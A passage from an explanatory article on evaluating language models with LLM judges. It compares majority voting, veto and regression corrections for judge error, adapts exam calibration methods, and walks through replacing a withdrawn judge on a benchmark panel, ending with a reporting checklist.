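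Other corrections include the constrained maximum-likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). No method can recover much information from a judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Does correction beat voting?

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared correction with voting in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. People also graded the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

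The researchers' regression applies the pass-rate formula to every combination of judge and tested model. This gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: one true score for each model and two error rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that best fit the pass rates and the available human verdicts. The table shows the error in the estimated share of valid comments.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
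|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human verdicts | 15.8 |
| Regression with human verdicts on five models | 1.2 |

The majority vote did badly at first mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. A comment needed eight votes to pass, so each missing verdict counted against it. Repairing the replies reduced the error by 10 points, so it makes sense to fix the grading program before trying anything more sophisticated. The veto worked because the judges rarely failed a comment. Its threshold of four votes also came from the human verdicts.

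The regression's advantage is smaller than it looks. The 1.2 is an average over six tests, each leaving out one model, while the 2.8 appears to be the largest error for any of the six. The models were also very similar, with five of them scoring between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that the left-out model matches the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points without using a judge. The regression also needs human verdicts on five models' comments, which took about 200 hours to label.

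The regression could still be useful when a judge changes, because a new judge would add only two unknowns, while grading the stored answers from all fourteen models would provide fourteen new pass rates. Jain and colleagues did not test this. Their method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every tested model, which Fiedler's results call into question.

### A method from school exams

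School exams have a similar problem, because each year's questions differ in difficulty but the scores need to mean the same thing. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, adapted one solution, fixed-parameter calibration, to AI benchmarks. In its simplest form, it assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ + d))

where α says how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and a higher d means an easier question. When a new dataset joins the benchmark, the program estimates α and d for the new questions but keeps the old questions' values fixed. The scale for θ therefore stays the same, and nobody has to test the old models again.

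With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points. On one collection of six datasets, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.91 for averaging 100 random questions. To work well, it needed results from dozens of models, and from about 100 models on that collection.

Habba and colleagues linked datasets, but their method could also link judges, because a question graded by a stricter judge behaves like a harder question. If α is 1 and the new judge lowers d from 0 to −1, the chance that a model with θ = 1 passes falls from 73% to 50%, but its estimated ability needn't change. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real change of judge. The method would fail, as simpler formulas do, if the new judge were stricter with some models than with others of the same ability.

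### Replacing one judge on a panel

Suppose 20 models have each answered a benchmark's 1,000 questions, giving 20,000 stored answers. Judges A, B and C grade each answer, and the majority verdict counts. The company behind C announces that it will withdraw C in 60 days. A sensible replacement process could go as follows.

The maintainers should check that they have every answer, each judge's separate verdict, the exact prompts and settings, and the judges' version names. If they stored only the panel's final verdicts, they can't tell how C voted, and they should have A, B and C grade the answers again before the shutdown.

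While C is still available, it should grade the anchor set at least twice more. This shows how much its verdicts vary by chance and whether it has changed since it produced the stored verdicts. C should also grade any human-labelled answers it has not seen. If the benchmark tests new models during the 60 days, C and all its possible replacements should grade the new models' answers.

To choose the replacement, the maintainers have each candidate grade the same anchors, which should include good and bad answers from several models and some of the hardest questions. They reject any candidate that passes or fails nearly everything, then compare the others' error rates, separately for each tested model where there are enough human verdicts. They should also check the panel's verdicts with each candidate included, because the candidate that is most accurate on its own may make the same mistakes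 as A and B. Suppose they choose judge D.

The maintainers can regrade the old answers with the new panel. D's vote can change the majority only where A and B disagree. If they disagree on 12% of the 20,000 answers, D needs to grade only those 2,400 to produce the same results as a full regrading. D should also grade a random sample of the rest, perhaps 1,000 answers, so that the maintainers know how strict it is in general. If the panel averages its judges' scores instead, D has to grade all 20,000.

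**People can check the changed verdicts.** Suppose C and D disagree on 800 of the 2,400 answers, so 4% of the panel's verdicts change. People grade a random 200 of the 800 without seeing any judge's verdict, and they agree with the new panel on 130. This suggests that about 520 of the changes are corrections and 280 are new mistakes, a net improvement of 240 verdicts, or 1.2 percentage points in accuracy. People should also check some answers on which A and B agree, in case both are wrong.

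**Compare every model's scores.** The results for the top three models might look like this:

| Tested model | Old score | Changed to pass | Changed to fail | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 71.0% | 12 | 20 | 70.2% |
| Y | 70.4% | 22 | 15 | 71.1% |
| Z | 64.0% | 18 | 19 | 63.9% |

The average score has barely moved, but Y is now ahead of X. With 1,000 questions, gaps of less than a point are too small to show which model is better under either panel, and the announcement should include that caveat.

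The benchmark's maintainers should publish the regraded scores as version 2 and keep version 1 online with its original scores. Models whose answers are missing should appear only in version 1. If the maintainers instead convert those models' scores to version 2 with a formula, they should mark the results as estimates and give them a wider margin of error.

Regrading every answer is usually cheap enough that calibration isn't worth the trouble. Li put the cost of a Gemini 3.1 Pro call with about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output at $0.00156. At that price, D could grade the 2,400 disputed answers for less than $4 and all 20,000 for about $31. Long documents and judges that reason at length would cost much more, perhaps thousands of dollars for a large benchmark. Human checks often cost more than the model calls, though. At the rate in the Singapore study, checking 200 answers would take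 more than 20 hours, and calibrating against human verdicts would take those hours too.

Calibration makes more sense when the old answers are missing, when their owners won't allow another company's model to read them, or when each one takes a lot of work to grade. In the last case, partial regrading is a reasonable compromise. Zhang and Yang simulated this for the Qwen upgrade, using the new judge for some proposals and calibrated old scores for the others. With 80 to 150 calls to the new judge, the resulting top 30% included 90% to 94% of the proposals selected by full regrading.

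Whichever method the maintainers use, readers need enough information to check the change for themselves. Drawing partly on Fiedler's reporting checklist, a benchmark should publish:

- the exact name and version of every old and new judge, with its prompt, its settings and the dates on which it graded
- the rule for combining verdicts, and the number of missing verdicts for each judge and each tested model
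- old and new scores side by side for every regraded model, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction
- each judge's pass rate for each tested model
- how often the old judge, the new judge and the panel changed their verdicts when they graded the same answers twice
- how the maintainers chose the human-graded sample, who graded it and how often those people agreed
- the values of a and b for each judge and for the panel, with margins of error, and separately for each tested model if possible
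- whether the scores are raw or corrected, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the margins of error include
- the answers and individual verdicts, unless the questions have to stay private
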